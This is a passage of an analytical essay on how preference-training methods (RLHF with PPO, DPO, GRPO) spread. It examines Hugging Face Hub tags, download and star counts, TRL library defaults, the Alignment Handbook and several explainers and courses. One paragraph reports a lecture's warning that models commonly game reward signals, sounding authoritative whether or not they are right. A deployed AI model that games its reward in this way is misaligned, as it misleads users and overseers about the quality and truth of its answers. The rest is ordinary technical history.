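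Developers can tag models on the Hugging Face Hub, which gives one possible measure of adoption. On 18 May 2024, nearly a year after the DPO paper, the Hub listed 2,044 models with the tag "dpo". At first sight, this suggests that DPO spread quickly among people who share models.

TRL added many of these tags itself. From version 0.7.5, it tagged any DPO model that users uploaded through it "trl-dpo", according to the release notes, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements, automatic tags for xxxTrainer*. Version 0.7.6, released the same day, 22 December 2023, replaced the single tag with several, according to the change log that Safety CLI reproduces. The automatic tag "dpo" probably dates from then.

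Before that day, developers had to add the "dpo" tag by hand, as the developer of the Anima model presumably did. A graph of newly tagged models could therefore jump at the end of 2023 even if developers trained no more DPO models than before. Counting by tag also favors TRL, because DPO models trained with it are tagged automatically, while those trained with other software are counted only if someone adds the tag. A high share of TRL models in the list would therefore be poor evidence that the library drove adoption.

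The number of tagged models is also larger than the number of models that someone trained with DPO. The first page of the list shows 30 entries, and at least eight are compressed copies, which take less memory to run. CapybaraHermes appears four times, as the original and three compressed copies. Another entry has KTO in its name. Removing the same proportion of compressed copies from the whole list would leave about 1,500 entries. However, Hugging Face had sorted the page by current popularity, and popular models probably attract more copies.

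The count excludes models that companies keep private, and it treats a student's experiment the same as a model with thousands of users. It is reasonable evidence that many people had tried DPO by May 2024, but it doesn't show how many companies used DPO in their products or whether people would have tried it without TRL.

### Downloads of RLHF models

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured use instead of counting models. They used the Hub's internal records of 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day to reduce the effect of automated software, and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads.

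The data on training methods cover the 200 most downloaded models in each week, a total of 2,875 models that account for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators read each model's documentation and labeled how its developer had trained it. Models with the RLHF label accounted for 0.1% of downloads up to 2022 and 4.1% in 2025.

Those percentages include models for images, speech and other purposes. Text generators made up only about a fifth of downloads in both periods, so their growing popularity can't explain the rise in RLHF's share. If every RLHF model was a text generator, RLHF's share of text-generator downloads rose from about 0.5% to 20%.

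The label is too broad to compare PPO, DPO and GRPO. Annotators could choose "Reinforcement learning from feedback", but had no separate option for DPO or GRPO. An annotator might have put a DPO model under this label, because people often call DPO a form of RLHF, or left it out, because DPO involves no reinforcement learning. The increase could reflect any of the three techniques or a mixture.

The RLHF figure is probably too low because annotators labeled models made from other models only by the last step. A compressed copy of an RLHF model therefore counted as a compressed model, not an RLHF one. The "dpo" tag can overcount, since a copy of a DPO model can count as another DPO model. Such copies matter increasingly because compressed models' share of downloads rose from almost nothing up to 2022 to 12.2% in 2025.

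Download shares also depend heavily on a few popular models. DeepSeek-R1 alone received 2.8% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One popular model can therefore raise RLHF's share considerably, even though it is only one case of adoption.

Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend using them for broad trends. One such trend in their figures is that models trained with human or automated feedback went from rare to common among the Hub's most downloaded text generators. The figures can't show whether this change followed explainers, library support or famous models, because all three came between the two periods compared.

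### Library downloads and GitHub stars

Data on the use of TRL would be more direct evidence about libraries. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) compares TRL with eight other libraries. The table gives the figures for six of the nine as of 31 March 2026. Stars are users' bookmarks of projects on GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code.

| Library | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
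|---|---|---|
| TRL | 3,000,000 | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| Tinker | 363,300 | 3,000 |
| veRL | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

TRL has about eight times as many downloads as any other library in the comparison but comes third in stars. LLaMA-Factory has by far the most stars but fewer than 1% of TRL's downloads. Whether TRL seems to dominate post-training therefore depends on which measure is used.

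Both figures are poor measures of use. A star takes one click, never expires and doesn't show that the person ran the code. A download can come from an automated test that reinstalls the library each time a developer changes a program. A company can also download a library once and use it on hundreds of machines. Torchtune came second in downloads even though its last release was 11 months old, so its downloads may come more from existing software that keeps installing it than from new users.

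The libraries also overlap. LLaMA-Factory relies on TRL for PPO and for preference methods including DPO, so some of its users add to TRL's downloads. Unsloth and Axolotl, two other popular fine-tuning tools, also build on TRL, so Hugging Face left them out of the comparison. More people therefore use TRL than choose it by name. But some who use it through another tool may not know they are using it, and TRL's documentation can hardly have persuaded them to adopt a technique.

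Download figures also don't reflect the size of the models being trained. Hugging Face rates veRL as better suited than TRL to very large models, and veRL has been tested at 671 billion parameters, the size of R1. One team using veRL for such a model may affect more people than thousands of TRL users running small experiments, but would add few downloads.

Neither measure shows which techniques people used. TRL offers more than 75 post-training methods, and someone who downloads it could use it for SFT, DPO or GRPO, or never use it. Hugging Face concedes that TRL's full reach is hard to measure because "most deployments are private". The company also has an interest in making its library look important, though it published the star counts that put TRL third.

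### What the order of events can show about cause

The order of events is most useful for ruling out causes. Hugging Face's explainer did not lead OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind to RLHF, and TRL did not lead DeepSeek to GRPO, because in both cases a lab had trained the prominent model before the explainer or library support appeared.

The dates also show that library support wasn't enough to get a technique adopted. PPO was in TRL for years before many people used it for RLHF, although the lack of good open models and data weakens that evidence. Explainers weren't enough either. Argilla's August 2023 post taught both DPO and chain of hindsight, which trains a model on answers together with written feedback about them, but only DPO became a standard part of post-training. DPO had just gained TRL support, which fits the view that ease of use drove adoption, but it may also have been the better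 method.

The order can't show that explainers or libraries caused the adoption that followed them. DPO's simplicity and low cost could have attracted the TRL team, Argilla's writers and model developers independently. The first team to write about DPO would then come first in the table without having influenced the others. Argilla was also both a writer and an adopter, since it later released Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model tagged "dpo".

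Adoption can also influence which methods libraries support. Hugging Face keeps newer methods in an experimental part of TRL and decides which to move to the stable part by weighing how much people use them against the work needed to maintain them. Maintainers may make a similar judgment about which methods to add to TRL in the first place, since they have limited time and want to add what users will ask for.

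Monthly counts of new models, with the technique and software recorded for each, would provide a better test. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers released 10 DPO models in June 2023 and 20 in July. A count of 40 in August, after TRL added DPO, would continue the same rate of growth, but if the count were 200 and TRL users accounted for most of the increase, the library would be a likely cause. The tags can't provide real counts for these months because TRL only began adding them automatically in December.

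This chronology includes almost no companies that fine-tune models for their own use. If explainers and libraries had their largest effect on these companies, that effect would not appear in public release dates.

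## What library defaults decide

Companies that fine-tune models for their own use may be the most likely to run a library with its default settings. A team might choose DPO because Meta used it for Llama 3, and still take the loss function, learning rate and first dataset from Hugging Face. In that case, the library would affect the model but not the choice of technique.

### What a TRL user gets without choosing

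Hugging Face's project page for its TRL 1.11 library gives example code for five trainers, one each for SFT, GRPO, DPO, KTO and reward models. Each example trains a very small Qwen model on a public dataset. The GRPO example uses a collection of math problems, with a reward that checks whether the answer is right. The DPO and reward model examples both use UltraFeedback.

The DPO example specifies only the model and the dataset. The current documentation, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, lists what TRL fills in:

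- the original DPO loss, which TRL calls "sigmoid", with the starting model as the reference model
- a $\beta$ of 0.1
- a learning rate of 0.000001
- three passes through the data, with eight pairs at a time on each processor
- a limit of 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer together
- no evaluation during training

The token limit can change what a model learns. If a prompt has 600 tokens, the answer has 700 and the limit is 1,024, TRL drops the last 276 tokens of the answer, so the model never trains on its ending. Version 0.9.4, from 2024, shortened the prompt first, according to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for that release. Someone who upgraded could unknowingly train on different text from the same dataset.

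The example dataset determines what "preferred" means for anyone who copies the code. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. For Zephyr-Beta, Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected one at random from the other three, instead of always using the worst, because they wanted more variety and a harder task.

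In 2023, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation for TRL 0.7.1 showed a sample from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It also included a toy dataset of seven pairs, in which "hi nice to meet you" is preferred to "leave me alone" as a reply to "hello", and Python is preferred to JavaScript as the best programming language. Users had to find real data themselves. The current version of the page has an example that runs as written and uses UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the preference judgments instead of people.

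### A menu of losses with settings made for DPO

TRL 0.7.1 offered only the original DPO loss. The current DPO trainer accepts 15 values for the loss, including IPO. Users can switch between them by changing one word, so difficulty can hardly explain why a user never does.

But changing only the loss doesn't test the other method fairly. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists the settings that each paper used. The paper on self-play preference optimization (SPPO), one of the 15 options, set $\beta$ to 0.001. A user who changes only the loss to SPPO keeps DPO's 0.1, which is a hundred times as high. The paper on noise contrastive alignment (NCA), another option, used 0.01. An engineer who tried several losses this way might conclude that DPO was best, when the settings just suited it better. Such informal tests would favor whichever method the library's defaults fit, and few of them would appear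 in a paper.

### The learning rate that DPO needed

Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of 1e-6 (0.000001) for DPO. For Zephyr-Beta, Tunstall and colleagues used a peak of 5e-7 for DPO and 2e-5 for SFT, which is 40 times as high. An engineer who reused a learning rate that worked for SFT would therefore have started DPO far too high.

TRL's default had the same problem. In 2023 its DPO trainer had its own default for $\beta$ but took the learning rate from Transformers, Hugging Face's general library for language models. That default, 5e-5, is reasonable for many kinds of fine-tuning, but it is 50 times the rate in the DPO paper and 100 times Zephyr-Beta's. TRL usually trains with the AdamW algorithm, whose steps grow roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so a user who kept the default would have changed the model about 100 times as much with each early update as the Zephyr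 team did.

In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that DPO needed "weird hyperparameters", and gave a learning rate of 5e-7 as his example. He also discussed an NVIDIA comparison in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO. NVIDIA had used a learning rate of 9e-6 for DPO, which Lambert noted people considered high compared with more successful experiments. That rate was still less than a fifth of TRL's default. A poor setting can therefore make a method look worse in published comparisons as well as in private trials.

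TRL's default learning rate for DPO was still 5e-5 in version 0.9.4, months after the Zephyr paper. A later edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists a lower default of 1e-6, the value in the DPO paper. DPO had already become popular among open-model developers before the change. Its early success cannot have come from a good default, since developers who succeeded with DPO in TRL had to override the original one.

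### The Alignment Handbook

Users could find better settings in the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's public collection of training recipes. A copy of its introduction on ecosyste.ms lists separate folders for recipes, the scripts that run them, and educational chapters. The Zephyr paper referred readers to the handbook for the full settings.

The Handbook's *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* reduce training to two commands, one for SFT and one for DPO. Full training needs eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, while a QLoRA version runs on one. A company could follow these instructions without knowing why the learning rate was set low.

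Hugging Face also corrected the recipe after publication, so readers of the paper would have missed the changes. Argilla found a few thousand pairs in UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had labeled incorrectly, and a bug in TRL's SFT trainer had been ending training early. After accounting for both, the team found that one pass through the data with a $\beta$ of 0.01 worked about as well as three passes with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

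The table compares the recipes with the library's defaults. The Handbook's learning rate and batch size come from the model description in alignment-handbook's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*.

| Settings | Learning rate | β | Pairs per update | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL 0.9.4 default | 5e-5 | 0.1 | 8 per processor | 3 |
| Zephyr-Beta paper | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 32 | 3 |
| Handbook, revised | 5e-7 | 0.01 | 128 | 1 |
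| TRL default in 2026 | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 8 per processor | 3 |

Even the current default differs from the recipe. The Handbook's run made about 480 updates. On the same data, a user with one processor and TRL's default settings would make about 23,000, using far fewer pairs per update and a peak learning rate twice as high. The default may suit the tiny model in the example, but it doesn't reproduce Zephyr-Beta.

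TRL's default learning rate doesn't suit everyone who uses LoRA. Hugging Face advises a rate of about 1e-5 for training LoRA's added weights, ten times the default. The Handbook's QLoRA model, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, used 5e-6. Users have to change the rate themselves, even though LoRA and QLoRA are popular with small teams.

The change in $\beta$ affects how far a model can drift. In the earlier moon-prompt example, the margin was 0.5 with $\beta$ at 0.1, but it is only 0.05 with $\beta$ at 0.01. The gap between the two changes would have to grow from 5 to 50 for the margin to reach 0.5.

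The Handbook's model did move far from its starting point. On test data, its average implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in log-probability, was −1.05 for chosen answers and −2.05 for rejected ones. Since $\beta$ was 0.01, the log-probability of chosen answers fell by about 105 on average, and that of rejected answers by about 205. Training separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones but also made the chosen ones less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. This happened in a recipe that Hugging Face published for others to copy. The current documentation warns that DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely, not by making chosen ones more likely.

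### How a choice reaches other libraries

Axolotl and Unsloth build on TRL, so they can inherit its changes. When Hugging Face announced version 1.0 of TRL, it acknowledged that even a changed default could become "someone else's incident". Such a change could alter training runs at a company that had never installed TRL directly.

Hugging Face had not planned for others to depend on TRL and, by its own account, "found out" that they already did. In response, it promised in version 1.0 to keep part of the code stable. For example, it will keep two outdated DPO options until version 2.0.

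Other companies' software shows similar links. The DPO trainer in Oumi (2025), a platform for training models, is a "light wrapper" around TRL's that adds support for images. The *Language Models* documentation from Cerebras, an AI chip maker, offers one ready-made DPO configuration as a starting point. Its name includes "zephyr_7b", a model that began as a small team's experiment in October 2023.

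When one library copies another's defaults, it can also preserve outdated ones. TRL has an option that periodically updates DPO's otherwise frozen reference model during training. An earlier version moved the reference model 90% of the way to the current model every 64 steps. The current version moves it 60% of the way every 512 steps, which matches the paper that proposed the idea. The *dpo config* documentation for EasyDeL, a separate library, lists the same option names with TRL's older values, 0.9 and 64. The option is off by default in both libraries, so few users may be affected, but the match strongly suggests that EasyDeL copied from TRL and did not pick up the correction.

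### Which version of GRPO users get

The *Paper Index* example for *DeepSeekMath* uses R1's settings instead of the paper's own, including a clipping limit, $\varepsilon$, of 10. A right answer can then become 11 times as probable before the limit applies, compared with 1.2 times at the more common value of 0.2, so clipping rarely has any effect. A user who believes this is the 2024 method is training with a considerably looser limit than that method used.

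Hugging Face's guide also uses R1's $\beta$ of 0.001 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model whose paper doesn't state a value for the KL penalty. According to the same entry, one feature works only if users set $\beta$ above zero, which implies that TRL's GRPO trainer now applies no KL penalty by default. The penalty was a central part of the RLHF objective, and users can now drop it by leaving the default unchanged.

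Some methods are also incomplete in TRL. TRL supports four of the five components of DAPO, the GRPO variant. It lacks the filter that removes groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Someone who selects "dapo" in TRL and reports no improvement has tested only part of the method. Similarly, iterative reasoning preference optimization generates new answers and builds new pairs in every round, but TRL provides only the loss, so users have to run the loop themselves.

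### Which methods become stable

TRL divides its methods into stable and experimental. Hugging Face promises not to change the stable ones in ways that break users' programs, except in a new major version. It may change or remove the experimental ones in any release without notice.

Hugging Face decides whether to promote a method to "stable" by weighing the work of maintaining it against how much it is used. The rule does not include safety or the trained models' benchmark scores. This is sensible for maintainers with limited time, since "stable" describes the code's interface. But an engineer who sees DPO labeled "stable" and ORPO labeled "experimental" could easily take the labels as a judgment of the methods.

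At version 1.0, in March 2026, TRL's stable methods were SFT, DPO, reward modeling, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), along with close variants. RLOO scores each answer against the average of the others, much as GRPO does. TRL still offered PPO, but not as a stable method. By version 1.11, KTO and a distillation trainer had joined the stable methods. ORPO, triple preference optimization, Nash learning from human feedback and the trainer that runs SimPO were still experimental.

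Hugging Face promotes methods based on usage, but it also promotes those it can make easy enough to maintain. It reduces the work by making the code for similar methods almost identical. For example, large parts of the RLOO and GRPO code match nearly line for line. A new method that resembles GRPO therefore has an advantage over an equally good one that works differently.

TRL makes it easiest to use new ideas that fit a method people have already adopted, and DPO is another example. IPO is available in the stable DPO trainer because it needs only a different loss. SimPO needs no reference model, and TRL runs it through an experimental trainer. However, the stable trainer does offer a version of the DPO loss that keeps the reference model and adopts SimPO's idea of dividing by answer length.

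This could produce a feedback loop in which companies avoid experimental methods, and low use then keeps those methods experimental. A method can still become stable, as KTO did within months of being a candidate for promotion at version 1.0. But KTO learns from single answers instead of pairs, so it meets a need that DPO doesn't.

TRL may soon influence users more directly, because Hugging Face plans to have it print advice during training that a beginner or an AI agent can act on. One sample message warns that many probability ratios are outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 and suggests a lower learning rate. That range corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. A run with R1's much looser limit could trigger the warning while working as DeepSeek intended.

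### Paid fine-tuning services

A company that pays a provider to fine-tune a model has even less choice, because it can use only the methods the provider offers. OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024, calling it preference fine-tuning, and added reinforcement fine-tuning for its o4-mini model in May 2025. Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning to Bedrock, its service for using and customizing models, in December 2025.

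These dates are too late to explain why DPO or reinforcement learning first spread. OpenAI offered DPO more than 18 months after the paper and several months after Meta described using it for Llama 3. These services may still matter for later adopters, who can't switch to ORPO or IPO by changing a line of code if the service doesn't offer them.

### Whether users keep the defaults

Library defaults matter only if developers keep them. No published study appears to have compared a large number of post-training runs with the defaults of the libraries used. Evidence from individual users suggests that some copy settings, but often from a recipe rather than the library.

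Several people have rerun the Handbook's recipe and uploaded the result under the original name. Two of these copies of *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, one of them by statking, use the same dataset as the original. Both descriptions still contain an automatic comment with instructions for the developer to proofread the page and then delete the comment. These users evidently left some things unchanged, though people reproducing a model have good reason to keep its settings.

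In *Question*, a discussion on Hugging Face, eengad asked whether the developer of a small Gemma model had used a $\beta$ of 0.1, calling this the Handbook's default. The reply was that the model used 0.01, as in the "original recipe", and that the newer default was probably 0.05. Both people wanted to know the standard value but disagreed about what it was. The Zephyr paper had used 0.1, and 0.01 came from the revision.

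The post *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, on DeepLearning.AI's forum, describes a different problem. A learner tried to run code from a workshop by two of Zephyr's developers, but it failed because the learner's software did not accept $\beta$ in that part of the program. The code used a $\beta$ of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5e-6, in line with the Handbook's QLoRA recipe, so the learner had good settings but could not use them until someone fixed the code.

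Hugging Face's change to DPO's default learning rate would allow a better test. Many model descriptions list the learning rate, so a researcher could compare DPO models trained with TRL versions from before and after the change. If 30% of models from the older versions used exactly the old default of 5e-5, and 30% from the newer ones used exactly the new default of 1e-6, that would be strong evidence that almost a third of users keep the default. If most models used 5e-7 both before and after, recipes would be the more likely influence. The test would probably underestimate how many people kept the old default, since few would upload a model that a bad learning rate had ruined.

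### The reply that libraries follow demand

A skeptic could say that TRL mostly reflects what people already want. Its rule for which methods count as stable depends on usage, and Hugging Face wrote that refusing to add immature methods would make TRL "irrelevant within months". On this view, DPO is on the front page because it is popular, and removing it would send users to other libraries.

TRL's failures support the skeptic. Hugging Face once added Judge, a general tool for comparing model outputs, to the library. It looked reasonable, but almost nobody used it because it didn't match how people evaluated models. Being in the most downloaded post-training library was not enough to create demand for it. The history of DPO's default learning rate also supports the skeptic, since Hugging Face changed it after other developers, including its own Zephyr team, had shown what worked.

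But people who want a method rarely want particular settings. People wanted DPO after Zephyr-Beta and GRPO after R1, but few of them probably had an opinion about a clipping limit of 10 or which end of a long answer to cut. Hugging Face had to choose something, and users who didn't know there was a choice could not object. The skeptic is probably right about which techniques TRL promotes, but much less so about the settings people use with them.

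## What explainers and courses taught

Developers who override a library's default have usually learned of a better value, often from a tutorial or course. Tutorials also give reasons for using a technique, which a few lines of example code do not. The material developers learned from should include some evidence of safety if that evidence led them to choose RLHF, DPO and GRPO, and should recommend these techniques mainly for being simple if ease mattered more.

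### Seven explainers and courses

The table compares seven explainers and courses from 2022 to 2026. Hugging Face's 2022 post and the slides from Yang's Stanford lecture teach RLHF with PPO. So does a May 2023 blog post by Chip Huyen, who writes about machine learning engineering. Later that year, Sebastian Raschka covered RLHF and six alternatives in *LLM Training*, an article for his newsletter Ahead of AI.

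The remaining rows cover courses. Hugging Face's smol course teaches people to fine-tune small models and includes a unit titled *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. In July 2025, DeepLearning.AI released *Post-training of LLMs*, a 76-minute course taught by Banghua Zhu. The last row covers the DPO lecture from Lambert's 2026 course.

| Text | Audience | Techniques | Main reason given | Safety evidence | Limits mentioned |
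|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, RLHF post | People who know some machine learning | RLHF with PPO | Nobody can write a formula for good text | None | Harmful or false answers, costly data, raters who disagree |
| Yang, slides | Stanford students | RLHF with PPO | Nobody can write a formula for "safe" or "ethical" | None | Unreliable preferences, made-up facts, whose values count |
| Huyen | People new to language processing and reinforcement learning | SFT, RLHF with PPO | Better answers than SFT alone | None; reports more made-up facts | People's preferences differ |
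| Raschka | Newsletter readers | SFT, RLHF with PPO, six alternatives | Better results for InstructGPT and Llama 2 | A Llama 2 chart of harmlessness | RLHF is elaborate, alternatives are unproven |
| Hugging Face, smol course | People fine-tuning small models | DPO | Simpler and more stable than RLHF | None | Overfitting, weak results outside the training data |
| *Post-training of LLMs*, course page | "AI builders" who know the basics | SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO | Adapts a model to a task | None | None |
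| Lambert, DPO lecture | Students of his course | DPO and five variants | Makes post-training accessible | None | Chosen answers can become less probable, slightly lower peak quality |

Only Raschka presents a measurement of harm. He reproduces a chart from Meta's Llama 2 paper in which both helpfulness and harmlessness improve over successive rounds of RLHF, and concludes that RLHF is worth the effort. But Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and combined their scores. The chart is therefore evidence for RLHF with a reward built for safety, and a company that runs the same algorithm on general chat preferences can't expect the same result.

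Huyen writes that OpenAI began studying human preferences when people thought of them as crucial for AI safety, but that they turned out to make for better products too, "which attracted a much larger audience." She also points out that RLHF made InstructGPT invent facts more often than SFT alone did, though raters still preferred the RLHF model overall. Published about five months after ChatGPT came out, her post gave readers with no background in the field a reason to doubt that RLHF makes models more truthful.

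In the later courses, safety appears mostly as a stated goal. An introduction to the smol course's preference unit, *Introduction to Preference Alignment with SmolLM3*, tells learners they will use DPO to create "more helpful, harmless, and honest AI assistants." The DPO unit includes no test of harmlessness or honesty. In its sample preference pair, the chosen answer begins to explain quantum computing and the rejected one says the subject is complex.

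DeepLearning.AI mentions a "safer assistant" as one possible goal, along with adjusting a model's tone and making it more accurate. In its DPO exercise, learners change the identity of a chat assistant. This teaches the method well because anyone can see whether it worked, but it presents DPO as a general tool for changing behavior. Whether the new behavior is safer depends on the preference pairs the learner supplies.

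### From a company blog to a university course

Yang's slides credit Hugging Face's post and a lecture from another Stanford course, CS224N. Her three headings for modern RLHF are language model pretraining, reward model training and fine-tuning with RL, almost word for word the headings in the post. A student, Storch (2023), wrote up Yang's lecture in *Lecture 4*, which repeats the three steps. Storch dates the lecture to 17 April 2023, a little over four months after the post appeared on Hugging Face's blog, and notes that she used no references beyond the lecture material.

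The explanation lost some detail as it was retold. Hugging Face explained the purpose of the KL penalty, and Yang gave it its own slide, but Storch's text covered the third step in one sentence and left the penalty out. Yang also ended by asking who provides the feedback and whose values it represents. Storch mentioned that experts and novices may judge differently but didn't raise the question of values.

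In the notes, Storch also writes that RLHF "has been shown to" reduce biases, among other benefits. That claim isn't in the text of Yang's slides, though Yang may have said it aloud. The InstructGPT paper, which is on the lecture's reading list, found no improvement on its tests of bias.

Yang gave a stronger warning about reward hacking than Hugging Face's post did. She taught that models commonly earn high scores without doing what people wanted, and that this can lead chatbots to sound authoritative whether or not what they say is true. The post doesn't make this argument, so university teachers probably added it, either in the CS224N lecture or through Yang herself.

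Other courses used the same sources:

- Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit Huyen on the page that introduces RLHF and Hugging Face's post on the page about reward models.
- McGill University's *Reinforcement Learning for LLMs / RLHF* (2024) marks its slides "Lambert", including one headed "Three phases of RLHF."
- At the University of Minnesota, Kang, de Langis and Koo, in *Lecture 16*, list Lambert among the people whose slides they borrowed in 2024. The 2025 version of *Lecture 16* has the same credit.
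- A December 2025 lecture at the University of Nantes links to the smol course, Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook and a blog post about DPO.
- *Alignment*, a 2025 lecture for an introductory course at the University of Amsterdam, takes its pictures of SFT from TRL's documentation.

Not every course drew on Hugging Face or Lambert. A 2026 course at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi used slides titled *Alignment & RLHF* and credits only Aggarwal, Turc and colleagues, who made them. How widely the Hugging Face post spread is also hard to determine, because a teacher could have taken a three-step account directly from OpenAI. Borrowed slides and figures are firm evidence only that Lambert and Hugging Face shaped how some students first pictured RLHF.

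No published survey appears to cover how engineers learned PPO, DPO or GRPO. The 2025 survey of AI engineers included questions about which podcasts and newsletters they follow, but not about which ones taught them a training method or whether they had already chosen the method by then. Without this data, nobody can say what share of the people who train models learned from any of these texts.

### Three steps, but not the same three

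Most of these writers divide the process into three steps, but they disagree about what the steps are. OpenAI's are SFT, reward model training and PPO. Hugging Face counts pretraining as the first step, followed by the reward model and PPO, and treats SFT as optional. Huyen's are pretraining, SFT and RLHF, which includes both the reward model and PPO. Raschka uses two versions, one like Huyen's for the whole process and one like OpenAI's for RLHF alone.

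The differences matter to a team deciding which training phases to skip. A reader of the Hugging Face post could reasonably go straight from a pretrained model to preference data. Huyen also allows this, but adds that using all three phases works best in practice.

Raschka calls his version "the canonical LLM training pipeline." Po (2026) still taught students at City University of Hong Kong a "Three-Step Blueprint for Human Alignment" in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*. Such names suggest that RLHF has one correct form, ending with PPO.

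The earliest text in the table is less rigid about this than some later ones. Hugging Face wrote in 2022 that nobody had thoroughly explored the design options. It saw no structural reason why other algorithms couldn't do better than PPO, and noted that DeepMind had used A2C in a similar setup. Yang kept this point in a slide on how Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind differed.

Raschka's own account of Llama 2 also differs from the standard picture. Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF and updated the reward models as it found new errors. The early versions used only rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and trains on the highest-scoring one. Meta added PPO later, and Raschka notes that it improved the final version.

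A team that found PPO too difficult could have kept the reward model and used rejection sampling, as Meta did at first. But a diagram that shows RLHF as three fixed boxes makes its stages look inseparable. This may have made DPO more attractive, because it seemed to be the way to avoid the whole process.

The explainers also said little about PPO, the part of RLHF that caused the most trouble. Raschka leaves its details out of his article and refers readers to four papers. Huyen gives the objective that PPO maximizes but not how PPO does it, and Yang has one short slide on the algorithm. Someone who had read all three could explain RLHF to a colleague but would still need a library and a good deal of experience to run it. The smol course, by contrast, covers DPO's loss, its data format and working code in a single unit. This supports the view that DPO stood out because it was easy to explain,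 since teachers could cover the whole method instead of an outline.

### DPO as a replacement for RLHF

Raschka gave DPO one paragraph in 2023. He reported its inventors' claims that it was more efficient and often produced better answers. He also doubted whether any of the six alternatives to RLHF would prove worthwhile, because no model trained without RLHF was yet competitive with Llama 2.

Andrew Ng praised the paper in his letter *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, writing that the researchers "seem to have replaced" RLHF with something simpler and more elegant. He also warned that it is easy to get excited about research before it has stood the test of time, and called himself "cautiously optimistic."

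Others repeated Ng's enthusiasm more than his caution. de Gregorio (2024), in *DPO, Open-Source's New Weapon in the AI War*, opened with the question "The end of RLHF?" and Ng's remark about a standing ovation. The same month, Kshitij Aggarwal presented the paper by Rafailov and colleagues on the website of the Austin ML Journal Club and said that a tweet by Ng had added to the buzz around it. Both used Ng's opinion as a reason to take DPO seriously, though neither had needed him to find out that it existed. Ng's endorsement rested partly on existing adoption, since he had mentioned that Mixtral, a prominent open model by Mistral, already used DPO.

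Later guides often presented the replacement as settled. Ludwig's *LLM Alignment with Preference Learning*, the documentation of an open-source training library, calls the older method expensive and "notoriously unstable" and offers trainers that run with the same command as ordinary fine-tuning. Wolfe's newsletter explainer, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, promises alignment "with limited hardware and minimal complexity." Both guides argue from cost and ease, and neither leads with safety.

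The smol course makes a stronger claim, that DPO is more stable and efficient "while achieving comparable or better results than traditional RLHF." That was a fair summary of the DPO paper, but not of the research available when Hugging Face rebuilt the course around SmolLM3, a model from July 2025. The Tsinghua researchers had published their results in favor of PPO more than a year earlier. Lambert's lecture covers both DPO's simplicity and its slightly lower performance ceiling.

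Teachers also disagree about how carefully DPO must be tuned. The education site DAIR.AI, in *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, describes the method as much more "hyperparameter-robust" than PPO, meaning that it works under a wide range of settings. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's recollection that people needed months to get the learning rate right. The smol course gives more useful guidance, recommending a rate between 5e-7 and 5e-6 and using 5e-7 in its sample code. An engineer who copied that code would have avoided TRL's mistaken old default.

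The same unit also reverses the effect of another setting, β. It says that a lower β keeps the model closer to the reference model, and that a higher β fits the preferences more strongly at the risk of overfitting. Lambert teaches the opposite, which matches the RLHF objective from which DPO is derived, where a higher β means a heavier KL penalty.

Because of this error, the course suggests lowering β if a model becomes repetitive or loses general abilities. This would let the model move further from the reference model and could make the problem worse. The mistake is understandable, because TRL's documentation describes β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", and β does also scale each update. But a learner who followed the advice and got poor results might well have blamed DPO.

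### The advice about reward margins

Engineers also learn from documentation how to tell whether training is working. For DPO, TRL reports the reward margin, the average gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. By February 2025, Hugging Face's guide to the DPO trainer told users to check this number on a graph. A version from March 2026 still said, "An increasing trend in the reward margin indicates that the model is improving".

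Hugging Face presented a rising margin as a sign of better responses directly above a visibly bad response from the trained model. Asked what Hugging Face is, the model started the same description of a platform for machine learning resources three times in one answer. This is weak evidence about DPO, because the model was tiny and its training had taken about three minutes on eight GPUs.

Hugging Face had removed the advice from its guide by August 2026. The current version defines the reward margin in a list of logged metrics but doesn't explain what an increase means. It also includes the warning that DPO mostly suppresses rejected answers. Anyone who learned from the old version would have to reread the page to learn of the change.

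The new guide also has a badge for the smol course, which gives the older explanation that DPO makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The course tells learners to watch for a smoothly falling loss. For any given pair, DPO's loss falls exactly when the margin rises, so this is much the same signal as a rising margin. However, the course also recommends testing on held-out data and comparing the model's answers with the reference model's. The old TRL guide did not mention either check next to its advice on margins.

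TRL's developers knew that people were reading too much into such graphs, but in March 2026 Hugging Face's own DPO guide still encouraged readers to take them as evidence that a run was working. When Hugging Face announced TRL 1.0 on 31 March, it complained that training is "still too often driven by vibes." It wrote that people see losses fall, rewards rise and a few samples improve, and "convince themselves the run is working."

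### Teachers who also built the tools

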